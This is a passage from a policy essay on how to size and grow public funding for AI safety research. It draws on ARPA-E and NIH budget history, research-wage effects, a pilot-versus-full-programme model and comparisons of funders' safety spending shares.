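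Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *ARPA-E and the FY2016 Budget Request* (2015).

| Fiscal year | Authorized, $ million | Requested, $ million | Appropriated, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 300 | – | 0 |
| 2009 | No fixed sum | 0 | 15, plus 400 stimulus |
| 2010 | No fixed sum | 10 | 0 |
| 2011 | 300 | 300 | 179.6 |
| 2012 | 306 | 550 | 275.0 |
| 2013 | 312 | 350 | 250.6 |
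| 2014 | Expired | 379 | 280.0 |
| 2015 | Expired | 325 | 280.0 |

ARPA-E was still spending its stimulus money in 2010, when its appropriation was zero. House appropriators gave that as their reason for refusing the $10 million request, according to the American Institute of Physics, though the later Congressional Research Service table shows no request for 2010. Averaged over 2009 and 2010, ARPA-E had about $208 million a year.

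Congress authorized a specific sum for the agency from 2011 to 2013 and appropriated between 60% and 90% of it. After the authorization expired, the appropriation rose by 12% and then held steady. The authorized figure had little visible effect on funding in either period. The agency got its money in 2009 because there was a new president and a very large spending bill whose authors needed programmes to fund.

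The 2007 law still mattered because it had already given ARPA-E a purpose, a management structure and special hiring powers, so Congress could fund it at once when the stimulus came. ARPA-E opened its first competition within about two months of receiving the money. Supporters of a safety institute could reasonably want a law for the same reason, even if they expect no money from it for years.

ARPA-E also started large. AIP (2010) reported that its first call drew 3,700 short proposals and that it asked for 334 full applications. It planned to spend up to $150 million on projects of mostly $2 million to $5 million each, enough to fund 30 to 75 of them, or at most about 2% of the short proposals. It had plenty of applicants, but staffing was a concern. The law required at least 70 technical and professional staff, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this could be too many at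 first, even for a $415 million agency.

### When money grows faster than people

A sudden increase in funding buys less research than its size suggests if there are too few researchers to hire. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes to pay and that training a scientist takes years. Using survey data on earnings, he found that higher federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignore this rise in pay may overstate the effect of the spending by 30% to 50%.

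Suppose a field has 50 researchers who cost $200,000 each, or $10 million in all. A government doubles the funding but can find only 25 more qualified people that year. If the whole $20 million goes to pay, the average rises to about $267,000. Spending has then risen by 100% and the workforce by 50%. Companies that hire from the same group must also pay more, so they may do less research.

The largest AI companies already set salaries for the most experienced researchers, and a $10 million public programme is too small to change them. Its posts for such people are more likely to stay empty. But other researchers seem easier to find, since Britain's Alignment Project turned away more than nine applicants in ten. A government can probably expand outside grants faster than an in-house testing team.

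Congress doubled the NIH budget from under $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, an average of about 15% a year. Over the next five years it grew by less than 10% in cash terms, which was less than inflation. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for researchers. Universities had hired people and built laboratories while the budget was rising, and more scientists were now applying for grants. The share of applications funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

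Arithmetic explains part of the squeeze. If a funder has a steady budget of $100 million and pays every grant in four equal yearly instalments, a quarter of its grants end each year, which frees $25 million for new ones. In this example, the budget then grows by 15% a year for five years and stops growing.

| Year | Budget, $ million | Available for new grants, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
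| 1 | 115 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 45 |
| 4 | 175 | 48 |
| 5 | 201 | 66 |
| 6 | 201 | 42 |
| 7 | 201 | 45 |

In year 6 the money for new grants falls by 36%, even though nobody has cut the budget, because instalments on earlier grants use up the rest. The doctoral students trained during the growth years would be looking for their first grants at about that time. A funder can reduce the drop by making shorter grants in the last years of growth, or by paying some grants in full at the start.

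This argument applies more to unpredictable growth than to growth itself. A budget that doubles over ten years rises by only about 7% a year, and universities could plan for that if they believed the schedule.

### The case for starting small

The usual argument for a small start is that nobody yet knows which research will work. A pilot lets officials find out before they spend much, and stop without dismissing hundreds of people. Howell found that first grants in the small-business programme did more than second ones, which is the kind of thing a government can learn only by trying.

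But learning depends on someone measuring and publishing the results, and there is no sign that anyone has done this for Britain's systemic safety grants. Safety research is also hard to judge in two years, because a safeguard may need to be tested on a more capable system that does not exist yet. Managers of large programmes can learn too, if they are willing to stop individual projects. By early 2015, ARPA-E had cancelled 21 of the more than 400 projects it had funded.

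Small programmes are also easier to start politically. An agency can often start a $10 million programme within its existing budget, while a $100 million one needs a public argument and takes money from people who will resist. But a small programme also has few recipients to defend it.

### The case for starting large

Some costs are the same whatever a programme's size. A testing institute needs secure computers, managers, lawyers, and at least one or two experts in each danger it covers. If these fixed costs come to $6 million, a $10 million budget leaves $4 million for further research, and a $20 million budget leaves $14 million. Doubling the budget would multiply the money for further research by three and a half. A pilot that is too small may produce poor results that are little guide to how the full programme would perform.

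A larger, longer commitment may also attract better people, since few researchers will leave a secure post for a body that might close next year. Goolsbee's work is a counterargument, because money cannot quickly increase the supply of experienced staff. But a government could promise a large sum over ten years and spend little of it in the first two, which would give recruits some security without requiring the institute to hire too quickly.

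The speed of AI progress is probably the strongest reason to move quickly. With a two-year pilot, six months of evaluation and a wait for the next budget, the full programme would not start until the fourth year, and by then the models under study would be long out of date. But fast progress also makes large commitments riskier, as ARIA found with the £18 million grant it cancelled.

The choice between a pilot and a full programme depends on how uncertain the government is, how much would be lost by waiting, and whether a good pilot would lead to expansion. In a simple model, a full programme costs $100 million and produces benefits worth $180 million if the idea is sound, and nothing otherwise. A $10 million pilot produces no benefits but shows whether the idea is sound.

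| Assumptions | Expected net benefit of starting large, $ million | Expected net benefit of a pilot first, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that the idea is sound | −10 | 30 |
| The same, but only half of good pilots lead to the full programme | −10 | 10 |
| 80% chance that the idea is sound | 44 | 54 |
| The same, but waiting for the pilot loses a fifth of the benefits | 44 | 25 |

In the first row, half the time the pilot avoids spending $100 million on a useless programme. The second row adds the problem from the budget studies that small programmes tend to stay small whatever their results. In the last row, the idea is probably sound and time is short, so starting at full size is better.

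Real pilots are less accurate than the one in this model, and nobody can put a reliable dollar value on preventing a disaster. But the model helps show why people disagree. Those who think dangerous AI is close will see delay as very harmful, while those who doubt that anyone yet knows how to do useful safety research will put more value on the information from a pilot. An intermediate plan would schedule yearly increases in advance and specify which results would stop them.

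### A third of the AI research budget

Advocates can also avoid a small start by asking for a share of AI research spending instead of a fixed sum. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that spending on safety should be comparable to spending on making AI more capable. They estimated safety's share of AI publications at 1% to 3%, though publication counts are a poor measure of spending because some papers cost a hundred times as much as others.

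Public funders appear to spend far less than a third of their AI research funding on safety, but how much less depends on what counts as safety and as AI research. The table gives rough shares calculated from some of the main budgets in Europe and North America.

| Funder | Safety spending counted | AI spending compared with it | Share | A third would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | About €3 million a year, from the 2025 testing tender | At least €1 billion a year | At most 0.3% | At least €333 million |
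| NSF | $10 million a year planned for safety grants, 2023–24 | $655 million requested for 2027 | 1.5% | $218 million |
| Canada | C$50 million, the institute's first sum | C$2.4 billion package | 2% | C$800 million |
| Britain | £240 million over four years for the institute | £2 billion AI plan | 12% | £667 million |
| NIST | Up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026 | At least $55 million | At most 18% | At least $18 million |

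These shares can't be used to rank the programmes because they are calculated differently. The EU share leaves out the AI Office's staff and all research grants, while the NIST share counts all of CAISI's work as safety research and none of the agency's other work. The British and Canadian totals include computing and help for businesses, which Bengio and colleagues might not count as research. The NSF share compares figures from different years.

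A legal minimum of a third would need an outside check on what counts as safety research, just as the proposed minimum for nanotechnology risk research would have needed one. It would also take time, because raising safety from 2% to a third of a fixed budget means multiplying its funding by almost 17. That would take 20 years at the NIH's growth rate of 15% a year, and just over four years even if the money doubled every year. The case for a much larger share is stronger than the case for exactly a third, which Bengio and colleagues did not derive from a costed list of projects. However, a rough target may be more useful in politics than a precise one that arrives too late.

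The size of a percentage pledge depends as much on the base as on the percentage. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Because the base was fixed, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI had broken up the team that month, and no law or contract let outsiders enforce the pledge.
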